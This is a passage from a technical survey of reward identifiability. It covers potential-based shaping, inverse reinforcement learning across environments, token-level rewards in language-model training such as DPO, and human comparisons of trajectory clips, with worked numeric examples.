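γ₁·E₁[Φ₁(s′) | s, a] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂·E₂[Φ₂(s′) | s, a] − Φ₂(s)

for every state and action, where the subscripts refer to the two environments. Suitable constants always satisfy these equations. If every solution has a constant for at least one of the potentials, the two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to a constant, provided that a single reward can explain both.

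In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues replaced this condition with a rank test that is easier to check. The test uses a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per environment. Each entry is the coefficient of a potential in the equations above, with signs chosen so that both halves of the matrix have the same form. With n states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. They ran 100 trials on randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, the value required for uniqueness. The rank condition also held on a grid of 100 cells where the agent's moves were more random in one environment than in the other.

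The two environments may also have the same dynamics and differ only in the discount factor. The equations then become

E[γ₁·Φ₁(s′) − γ₂·Φ₂(s′) | s, a] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s).

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so the left-hand side can't either. Rolland and colleagues point out that the reward is therefore unique under the same condition as a state-only reward in a single environment. The condition is that only constant functions have the same average over next states for every action. When it holds, γ₁·Φ₁ − γ₂·Φ₂ must be constant, and so must Φ₁ − Φ₂. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both potentials are constant.

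The ferry that can wait meets this condition. If two captains have the same rewards but different discount factors, their choices determine all five rewards up to a constant. The ferry that must keep moving does not meet it. Adding 1 to the reward for each outbound crossing and subtracting 1 from the reward for each return crossing still changes neither captain's choices.

### What more environments cannot settle

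Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose the ferry's captain dislikes rain, and the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on today's weather. The captain can't influence the weather, so a penalty for rainy days lowers the expected return of every policy equally. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and proved that when one is present, we can't determine the reward up to a constant from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

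This ambiguity is harmless as long as the captain cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore did not require the reward to be unique. They proved that every reward consistent with expert behaviour in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never unique, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow it down, and the learned reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

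They found the same in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes randomly. The model had 400 states, so a unique reward would have needed a rank of 799, but two versions with different amounts of randomness gave a rank of only 552. The learned reward still predicted the firm's choices in a third version with much more randomness. The reward became unique once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and investment.

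Another weakness of the rank test is that it requires exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this in an example with two states and two actions, where the expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 slightly raises the chance of staying there. The two environments pass the rank test however small this effect is.

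An expert whose actions have little effect chooses almost at random under any reward. The negative of the true reward therefore explains both experts' behavior nearly perfectly, and an analyst with limited data could easily infer it by mistake. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, the negated reward encourages it to leave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are using the principal angles between the environments' sets of averaged shaping terms. These angles describe how close the two sets come to sharing more than the constants. If the environments differ enough by this measure, a reward that explains both experts well will transfer to any dynamics. They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to dynamics close enough to the original. This does not contradict their 2023 theorem, because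 that theorem required exactly the same behaviour, while this result allows a small loss.

It helps to choose environments carefully when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly pick the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

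After n rounds, the guaranteed error across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. For an environment outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

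### Shaping that survives every change of dynamics

Changing an environment's dynamics can't reveal shaping on transitions if the discount factor stays the same. The potentials cancel along each sequence of states, whatever its probability. In the example, the reward in the second column of the table gives a return of 0.5 through A and 0 through B, as the true reward does. Both rewards therefore give x the same expected return whether it leads to A half the time, always or never.

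Rewards can still be open to redistribution after the dynamics change. If we observe the agent both when x leads to A or B with equal chance and when it always leads to A, the expected returns determine how much each route is worth relative to y, but not how a route's return is divided between its two steps. For rewards on transitions, potential-based shaping can change that division.

The uniqueness results above therefore depend on the assumption that rewards do not depend on the next state. In the second column, the average reward for taking x is 0 under the original dynamics and 1 when x always leads to A. A reward on state-action pairs can have only one value for x, so the assumption excludes this reward. The assumption may be wrong, because an agent might care about arriving at A and not about what it does there. With the same discount factor, its choices would look the same under any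 dynamics.

This kind of shaping does not affect choices in any such environment, so it is also harmless for transfer, as long as the potential at the end stays zero and the discount factor does not change.

### The same choices for different reasons

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is not a problem if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Someone who wants an agent to act well in the environment where the data came from can use any column of the table without identifying the true reward, since x beats y by 0.05 in all of them.

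When transitions are random, a ranking of trajectories alone is sometimes not enough even for this purpose. Under the true reward, the route through A ranks first, y second and the route through B last. Lowering the return through A from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps this order, but the average return of x falls to 0.15, so y becomes the better choice.

Economists have long had reason to want a reward that does more than reproduce behaviour. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to past behaviour can fail when used to evaluate a new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an analyst needs to know what investors want from trading, not just how they traded without the tax.

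The same applies to explaining why an agent acts as it does. The agent takes x for the chance of reaching A under the true reward, but for the chance of reaching B under the third column. Both explanations fit all its choices in the original environment, but they imply opposite ways to help it. Someone who relied on the third column might make x always lead to B, and the agent would then do better to take y.

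## Text written one token at a time

A language model answers a prompt one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. Chance can affect which token the model chooses, but each choice has only one possible result, because the token is added to the end of the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as an undiscounted decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The only reward is a score for the whole response, given when the model writes the token that ends it.

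Many researchers want to know which tokens contributed to that score. They look for a *token reward*, which gives each token a number that may depend on the text before it. The numbers in each response must add up to its score. The traveller could reach C through A or through B, but here only one path leads to each state, because the state is the whole text so far. The feasible set is therefore a tree with the prompt at its root.

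### Every split fits the scores

On the traveller's graph, a state's potential was the accumulated change in reward on the way to it, but we first had to show that all paths to it give the same sum. Texts written one token at a time form a tree, so only one path leads to each text and that step is unnecessary. If two token rewards give every response the same total, they differ by potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The potential of a text is the sum of the differences between the two rewards from the prompt up to that text. It is zero at the prompt and at every complete response, and can take any value at the unfinished texts in between.

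With two tokens, a and b, and responses of length three, there are 2 texts of one token, 4 of two tokens and 8 complete responses. Each text has one reward, for its last token, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 token rewards. The 8 totals are independent, because changing the reward for a response's last token changes only that response's total. The token rewards can therefore change in 14 − 8 = 6 independent ways that preserve every total, one for each unfinished text of one or two tokens. Per-period constants account for 2 of these, leaving 4 extra degrees of freedom, which matches the formula for routes.

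For a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of length T, the number of independent changes is

V + V² + … + V^(T−1) = (V^T − V)/(V − 1).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even three-token responses leave about 2.5 billion numbers free. If responses can vary in length, there is still one free number for each unfinished text after the prompt.

Suppose an automatic checker gives the response aba a score of 1 and the other seven responses a score of 0. The table shows three ways to assign token rewards that fit these scores. The eight token rewards it leaves out are zero in all three.

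| | Credit at the end | Credit at the start | Credit by prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a as first token | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| b as first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a after a | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| b after a | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a after ab | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b after ab | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Total for aba** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for any other response** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prospects column uses the chance of success as its potential. A model that chooses tokens at random succeeds a quarter of the time after writing "a" and half the time after "ab".

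The scores can't show whether aba succeeded because of its first token or its last, since the potentials allow any split of a single response's total among its tokens. But two responses that differ only in their last token share all their earlier rewards, so the difference between their scores equals the difference between the rewards for those last tokens. After ab, the reward for a is 1 higher than the reward for b in every column. At the first position, the difference is 0, 1 or 0.25 depending on the column, and it could be any other number.

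### Rewards that see less of the text

Limiting what the reward depends on can remove most of this freedom. The next table counts the changes that preserve every total, first for a vocabulary of two tokens and texts of length three, then in general.

| The reward may depend on | Token rewards | Free changes | Free changes in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text so far and the new token | 14 | 6 | V + … + V^(T−1) |
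| The position, the previous token and the new token | 10 | 4 | V(T − 1) |
| The position and the new token | 6 | 2 | T − 1 |
| The new token only | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the position, the new token and the token before it, all texts of the same length that end in the same token count as one state. The tree then becomes a graph like the traveller's. If the reward depends only on the position and the new token, any outcome can follow any other, so the set is rectangular and the reward is left open only to per-period constants. Using the same reward at every position removes those too, since the total for aaa is then three times the reward for a.

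However, these simpler rewards can't fit every list of scores. If the reward depends only on the current token and the one before it, the scores of aba and bbb must have the same sum as those of abb and bba. The checker's sums are 1 and 0, so neither this reward nor the two simpler ones can fit its scores.

Another approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that an agent's behaviour leaves a combination of weights undetermined exactly when the reward from that combination is a shaping, apart from any changes at states and actions that never occur. These combinations don't depend on the true weights.

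For example, suppose a model writes computer programs, and one feature is 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket. If every finished program closes its brackets, this feature always adds up to zero. It is potential-based shaping, with the number of open brackets as the potential, so its weight can't be found from finished programs, however many there are. A feature that counts lines doesn't cancel, so its weight can be found if programs differ in length. With d features, at most d weights can stay undetermined, but the inferred reward is right only if the features cover what the person cares about.

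### One offset per prompt

People who judge responses usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In the exponential choice model, their choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model.

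A reward learned from a million prompts therefore contains a million arbitrary offsets. If an answer to one prompt scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, we can't tell from the scores which is better. The potential of each prompt is now free as well, so a tree of three-token responses has seven free changes instead of six.

The offsets don't affect which model is best, because a model's answers don't affect which prompts it gets. Training algorithms use this by subtracting the average score of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, which reduces noise without changing the expected update.

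Developers often generate responses with one program and train the model with another, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities. To correct for this, developers weight each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, but they usually cap the ratio. Han and Hu found that the offsets can matter after all when the ratio is capped.

As an exaggerated example, suppose the training program gives a and b a probability of one half each, while the generating program writes a only a quarter of the time. The correct weights are 2 for a and 2/3 for b, and with these weights, adding a constant to every reward pushes the model equally towards a and b. If the weight for a is capped at 1.5, the push towards a becomes too weak, and adding 100 to every reward trains the model to write b more often. Han and Hu restore the balance by estimating the covariance between the reward and the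 weighted update, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that covariance.

### Rewards written as probability ratios

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, relies on the freedom to choose the offsets. Developers commonly want a model π that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model π_ref, so they subtract a penalty for the distance between the two, with weight β. The best model for prompt x then gives response y the probability

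π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore drop it and train the model directly, without a separate reward model, by adjusting its probabilities until the log-ratios predict the human choices. They proved that, for a given reference model and β, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log-ratio of this kind, because exactly one offset makes Z(x) equal to 1.

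This reward need not be the one people had in mind. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, with β = 1 and a reference model that finds both equally likely. The log-ratios are 0.57 and −1.43. If the reference model instead gives the better answer a probability of 90%, the log-ratios are 0.09 and −1.91. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the individual values depend on the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did not need the true reward and sought only "an arbitrary reward function from the optimal class".

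The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio also yields a reward for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the equivalence to potential-based shaping and showed that, for each token a that extends text s to s′,

β·log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the highest expected total reward from s onwards, after subtracting the penalty. It is zero once the response is complete. The log-ratio is thus the original token reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. DPO can represent every class of token rewards in this way, provided people compare finished responses to the same prompt.

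Suppose the reference model chooses a and b with equal probability, and β is about 0.455, so that exp(1/β) = 9. The best model for the checker's scores then makes aba nine times as likely as any other response. It writes a first with probability 3/4, then b with probability 5/6, then a with probability 9/10. The log-ratio rewards, which assign credit to each token, are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.27. All three columns of the earlier table lead to this same model and these same rewards, although none of the columns contains these rewards.

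The split also changes with β. As the penalty becomes very weak, the three rewards for aba approach zero, and the reward for a first token of b approaches −1. As the penalty becomes very strong, the three rewards for aba approach 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Developers choose β to control how far the model may move from the reference, so the split can't simply be what the judges thought of each token.

Log-ratios may still help locate errors. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. Both changes stood out in the token rewards of a DPO-trained model. The equation explains how this can happen. A false salary makes a good final judgement less likely, so V falls at that token, even if the judge gives a reward only at the end.

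Rafailov and colleagues presented this as early qualitative evidence that needed larger studies, and later evidence is less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined the token rewards for a pair of responses and found that DPO did not give precise token-level preferences. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked DPO's token rewards during training. The 20% of tokens with the largest rewards at earlier stages had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end, so how important a token appears depends partly on when training stops.

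### What can settle the split

The most direct remedy is to collect a reward for every step, which is called process supervision. This takes a lot of human effort, so many methods instead estimate how each token changes the response's expected reward.

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, did this for machine translation. They took the two likeliest next tokens after a shared beginning, had a model complete the translation three times from each, and averaged the quality scores from an automatic metric. Training on pairs built this way raised a DPO model's accuracy at picking the better token from 57.4% to 66.0% (guessing would give 50%). With another training objective, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 64.4%. The labels measure how good the finished translation is likely to be, as in the column for prospects, not what a token is worth in itself. The test labels came from the same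 procedure, so the gain shows that the model learned to predict those estimates.

A token's *advantage* under some policy is the amount by which it raises the expected final score if that policy writes the rest. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. These advantages are the original reward after potential-based shaping, with the policy's expected final score as the potential.

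Jia and colleagues also warned that rewarding each token with the expected score, the Q-function, can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the four responses that begin with b each score 0.9 and aba still scores 1. If the rest of the text is random, the expected scores after each token of aba are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.75. A response that begins with b gets 0.9 three times, or 2.7, so it wrongly ranks above aba. Advantages avoid this by subtracting the expected score before each token from the expected score after it. Their sum for any response is its score minus 0.575, the expected score at the prompt, so aba gets 0.425 and a response that begins with b gets 0.325.

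Other methods divide the score by a fixed rule. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides it among sentences by a bargaining procedure and then among the tokens in each sentence. The shares are never negative and always sum to 1, so a good response cannot contain a token with a negative reward. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks parts of the response to estimate which tokens caused success, then gives those tokens more weight.

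*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME, which attribute a model's output to parts of its input, and presents the result as potential-based shaping. But both methods analyse the finished response, so the same opening word can earn different amounts depending on what follows, which can't happen with a potential that depends only on the text so far.

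In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a model rescore its tokens after reading instructions for the task, then centre the scores so that they sum to zero within each step. They proved that these scores are differences of potentials along any one sampled text, but noted that their method does not guarantee the same best policy, which would need one fixed potential for all texts. The potential can vary between texts because the average used for centring includes tokens that come later in the step.

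Knowing how a score arises can further narrow the ways to split it among tokens. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes database queries that several automatic checks score separately. For each check, the method replays the response with and without the information that the check uses, and gives most of the credit or blame to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. If only the selected column is wrong, the penalty falls mainly on that column instead of the whole query. The method uses evidence beyond the score, but it still assumes that the tokens whose probabilities change most are the ones the check depends on.

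### Faster training is not evidence about the true reward

Token rewards that add up to the same total for every text have the same best model. One that trains a model faster is a more useful training signal, but that doesn't make it the true reward. Koo and colleagues expected their method to speed up learning, but not to produce a better optimum by itself. On a set of helpfulness prompts, the average test reward was 5.94 with the whole score at the end, 5.91 with SHAP and 5.86 with LIME. A tuned combination of SHAP and LIME reached 6.58. The tuning searched for weights that gave good results in training, so we can't infer from them how the people behind the scores valued each token.

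*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes its token rewards from the model being trained. It reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of a standard method that uses only final scores, and 12.9% higher test accuracy. It justifies these rewards by arguing that every language model is optimal for some token reward. That is true, but it is equally true of a model trained on reversed preferences, so it can't show that the reward is right.

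The choice of split affects their method less than this suggests. The method adds up the log-ratios from the prompt to the current token and compares the sums at the same position across answers to one prompt. Each sum equals the reward so far plus the value of what is still to come, minus the value of the prompt. Shaping moves reward between the first two terms without changing their total, and the prompt's value cancels in the comparison.

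Learning a good policy doesn't require the true split either. Jia and colleagues fit step rewards to the total scores by least squares and then train on them as if they were the true ones. They proved that the resulting error in a policy's expected return is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C·log(N/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored trajectories, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The bound concerns returns and not individual rewards, so it holds however the fitted reward divides the credit.

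The number C is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach some state and take some action there. Earlier analyses used the same factor for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. The theorem needs less data because C is smaller, but this depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. In a tree of tokens, the last state and action contain the whole response, so the two factors are equal and the theorem does not reduce the data needed.

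## Comparing clips that begin in different states

All answers to one prompt begin in the same state. People who judge a robot or a game-playing program often watch clips, which are short stretches of a trajectory and may begin in different states. The traveller's routes hid shaping partly because they all had the same start, so comparing clips with different starts reveals some shaping.

If there is no discounting, the potentials inside a clip cancel as they do along a route, so shaping adds

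Φ(end) − Φ(start)

to the clip's return. Suppose clip 1 returns 1 and clip 2 returns 1.5. The potential goes from 0 to 2 over clip 1 and from 5 to 6 over clip 2. The shaped returns are 1 + 2 = 3 and 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the order flips. In the exponential choice model with β = 1, a person would choose clip 2 about 62% of the time under the true rewards and about 38% under the shaped ones, so someone who saw enough choices could rule out this potential.

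Shaping can affect how people compare two clips even when both begin in the same state. If the clips end at potentials of 2 and 6, shaping changes the gap between their returns by 4. Whole trajectories with a shared start avoid this when the potential is zero at the end or discounting shrinks its contribution to zero. Clips stop midway, so they must share both their start and end states for the gap to stay the same under every potential.

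The best-known use of clips is in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People chose the better of two clips from games or simulated control tasks, and the clips did not have to begin in the same state. A neural network then learned the reward function that made these choices most likely under the exponential formula, with each clip scored by the sum of its rewards, called the *partial return*. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that several other methods for learning from clips require a shared start, which some environments can't provide.

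### Clips of every length

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.8 that if people compare all possible clips, of every length, and choose by the exponential formula with a known β, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. This rules out shaping, added constants and changes of scale.

The proof compares a single step from s to s′ with an empty clip, which consists of the state s alone. The log-odds of the choice again give the difference between the two returns, which is the step's reward, since the empty clip returns 0. With β = 1, a step that people prefer to the empty clip 73% of the time has a reward of about 1.

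Both clips in this proof begin in the same state. Comparing them detects shaping because they end in different states, so the step gains γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the empty clip gains nothing. The theorem's strength therefore comes from comparing clips of different lengths, not clips with different start states. It is also unclear how a person would interpret an empty clip. Without empty clips, comparisons between single steps determine the rewards up to a constant c. Comparing one step with two then determines c as well, because adding c to every reward adds c to the shorter clip and c + γ·c to the longer one.

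The theorem depends just as much on the noise model. If β is unknown, the 73% could come from a reward of 1 with β = 1 or a reward of 0.5 with β = 2. If people choose the worse clip one time in ten regardless of the gap in reward, the formula with β = 1 gives the same value, log 9 ≈ 2.2, to every step with a positive reward.

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less about the reward than comparisons of clips, even with the same noise. By Theorem 3.9, they cannot rule out potential-based shaping that gives all permitted start states the same potential. A ranking of lotteries leaves the same ambiguity and also leaves the reward's scale undetermined, but here the known β fixes the scale.

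Theorem 3.10 covers people who compare clips of every length and never make mistakes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes how they rank the clips. Any change that preserves the ranking must keep the order of the single-step rewards and leave zero rewards at zero, except on impossible transitions, where rewards can change arbitrarily. Which other changes within these limits preserve the ranking depends on the environment.

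In one of their examples, an agent in a single state can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is as good as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the rewards, so only their scale is free. If there are instead two start states that each lead straight to the end, with rewards of 1 and 3, no clip combines the two rewards, so rewards of 1 and 100 would rank the clips the same way.

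### Clips of one length

Researchers usually show people clips of equal length. Skalse and colleagues left open how limits on clip length would affect their results, but we can work out the answer for a single fixed length. Suppose people compare all possible clips of exactly L steps, starting from any state, with a known noise model and no discounting. An invisible change d to the reward must then shift the return of every clip by the same amount.

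The first L steps of any path of L + 1 steps form one clip, and the last L steps form another. The two clips share every step except the path's first and last. Since both clips shift by the same amount, d must be the same for those two steps, and therefore for any two transitions that can occur exactly L steps apart.

When the ferry has the option to wait, it can get from any crossing to any other in some multiple of L steps, whatever L is, so all its rewards must change by the same constant. By contrast, comparisons of endless trajectories that start from the island leave the potentials of both ports free.

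The ferry that must keep moving shows that clip length can matter. If clips have two steps, each contains one outbound and one return crossing, so raising every outbound reward by 1 and lowering every return reward by 1 leaves every clip's total the same. If clips have three steps, starting a clip one step later replaces a crossing in one direction with a crossing in the other. The two rewards must then change equally for the change to be invisible, so the only invisible change is adding the same constant to every reward. In general, suppose clips have L steps, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the lengths of all cycles have greatest common divisor p. The number of independent invisible changes, including the constant, is then the greatest common divisor of L and p.

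As the traveller's shortcut showed, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can end early. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but each step now gives +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. In their experiments on such grids, learning from partial returns failed badly until they added a workaround. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

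They also point out that single-step clips can't reveal the discount factor, because no reward in such a clip is discounted.

### Within one start state or across several

Comparing only clips that start in the same state leaves more freedom in the reward, and how much harm this does depends on whether the agent can influence where the clips begin. The table applies when people judge clips by partial return with known exponential noise, and it excludes transitions that can't occur.

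| People compare | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectories with the same start | Shaping, with a separate potential at each start state |
| Whole trajectories with any permitted start | Shaping, with one common potential at all start states |
| Single steps out of the same state | One number per state, added to every reward for leaving it |
| Single steps out of any state | One constant |
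| Clips of every length, including empty ones | Nothing |

When people compare whole trajectories, the separate potentials are harmless, like the per-prompt offsets of a language model, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. But the agent can often steer towards a state where a clip begins. Suppose people compare the traveller's two moves out of A, and the two moves out of B, but never compare a move from A with one from B. Adding 100 to both rewards for leaving B then changes none of people's choices. A traveller trained on the altered rewards would always go through B, although the best route goes through A.

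Comparing steps from different states removes this freedom, but only if people judge each step by its reward alone.

### Judging clips by regret

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by partial return. They describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

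They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. If V(s) is the highest return still available from state s and every action has one certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [return + V(end)].

A clip's regret is zero if every move in it was optimal and positive otherwise. People choose between clips by the usual exponential formula, with regret in place of return, and prefer the clip with less regret.

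Shaping cancels again under this model. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping changes the return from any state s to the end by −Φ(s), so V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). The new regret is

[V(start) − Φ(start)] − [return + Φ(end) − Φ(start) + V(end) − Φ(end)],

and all four potential terms drop out.

In the example, suppose V falls from 4 to 3 over clip 1 and from 6 to 3 over clip 2. The regrets are 4 − (1 + 3) = 0 and 6 − (1.5 + 3) = 1.5. After shaping, V falls from 4 to 1 over clip 1 and from 1 to −3 over clip 2, and the regrets are still 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 and 1 − (2.5 − 3) = 1.5. Someone who judges by regret prefers clip 1 under both sets of rewards, so their choices no longer rule out the potential.

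When actions have uncertain outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare V(s) with the expected return of the chosen action, so luck doesn't affect regret. Regret is then the negated sum of the chosen actions' advantages under the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that these advantages determine a reward on transitions up to shaping and redistribution. Exact regret comparisons across all states also determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. They leave no additive constant undetermined, because every state has at least one action with zero regret.

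Knox and colleagues proved that ranking clips by regret identifies all the optimal policies in the environment where people made the comparisons, even without noise. Clips with zero regret rank highest, and together they show every optimal action in every state. A noiseless ranking by partial return doesn't always identify all the optimal policies. The regret model leaves more rewards possible than the partial-return model with known noise, but all of them have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

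### Experiments with people

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to test which model describes people better. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 on most steps. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Workers recruited online learned the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

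Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people more often chose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for both gaps with enough data to test. This is evidence against a model based on partial return alone, because the start and end states don't matter in that model.

The regret model also predicted choices better, with an average loss on held-out data of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to assigning probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% to the choices people actually made. The regret model's advantage is clear but modest, and both models leave most of the variation in choices unexplained.

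Knox and colleagues also used the choices to learn rewards. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But they had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without those data it led to worse driving than acting at random.

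The experiment covered one small task with deterministic outcomes, and its subjects knew the rewards. In a complex task, people may not be able to tell how good a position is. The regret model also takes more computation, since a program must re-estimate the best achievable returns whenever the candidate reward changes.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can change how people judge clips. The clips in each pair had the same start state and length, so when outcomes were deterministic, the partial return and regret models could disagree only because of where the clips ended. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Showing people either measure made their choices follow it more closely.

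Training people to use one of the two measures also worked, with ten people per group. When people then moved to an unfamiliar game, only the training in partial return still had a clear effect. Even so, untrained people's choices in that game fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return.

Wording had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed small effects. The instructions people received may therefore partly determine whether a set of clip comparisons can reveal a potential.

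### People who are wrong about the future

A person who judges by regret needs to know what the best policy could still achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example of how a mistaken belief about this can distort the inferred reward. A robot should reach a treasure at the right of a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer clips in which it moves left. A program that uses the true layout and models the person as knowing it will then infer a large reward at the left edge.

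They propose the *bootstrapped return*, which is a clip's return plus the person's estimate of the return that will follow. The program learns this estimate together with the reward, so the estimate need not be correct. Assmus and colleagues use a similar score, but in theirs people estimate how the policy they are watching would continue, so they don't need to know the best policy.

The next table shows how shaping changes each score if the values change with the reward as above.

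| Score of a clip | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| Return | Φ(end) − Φ(start) |
| Return + V(end) | −Φ(start) |
| Return + V(end) − V(start) | 0 |

Under the bootstrapped return, only comparisons between clips that start in different states can reveal a potential, wherever the clips end. Marklund and Van Roy proved, under two assumptions about how preferences between clips relate to long-run preferences, that if a reward and a value estimate together fit all comparisons, the reward implies the right long-run preferences.

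A test of this method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the shared reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the two clips ended in the same state, because the value estimates then cancelled. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the test shows the method can work but not that real people judge this way.

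### Mistaking value for reward

Many programs are still built on the assumption that people compare clips by partial return, even though people may also be considering what will happen after each clip ends. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the rewards that Christiano and colleagues learned already reflected anticipated reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learning method assumes partial return.

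Suppose such people compare single steps out of all states, and each action has one certain outcome. The program takes minus the regret of each step to be its reward, up to a constant:

R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s).

As with the advantages of tokens, this is the true reward after shaping, so the mistake is harmless if the leftover constant doesn't matter.

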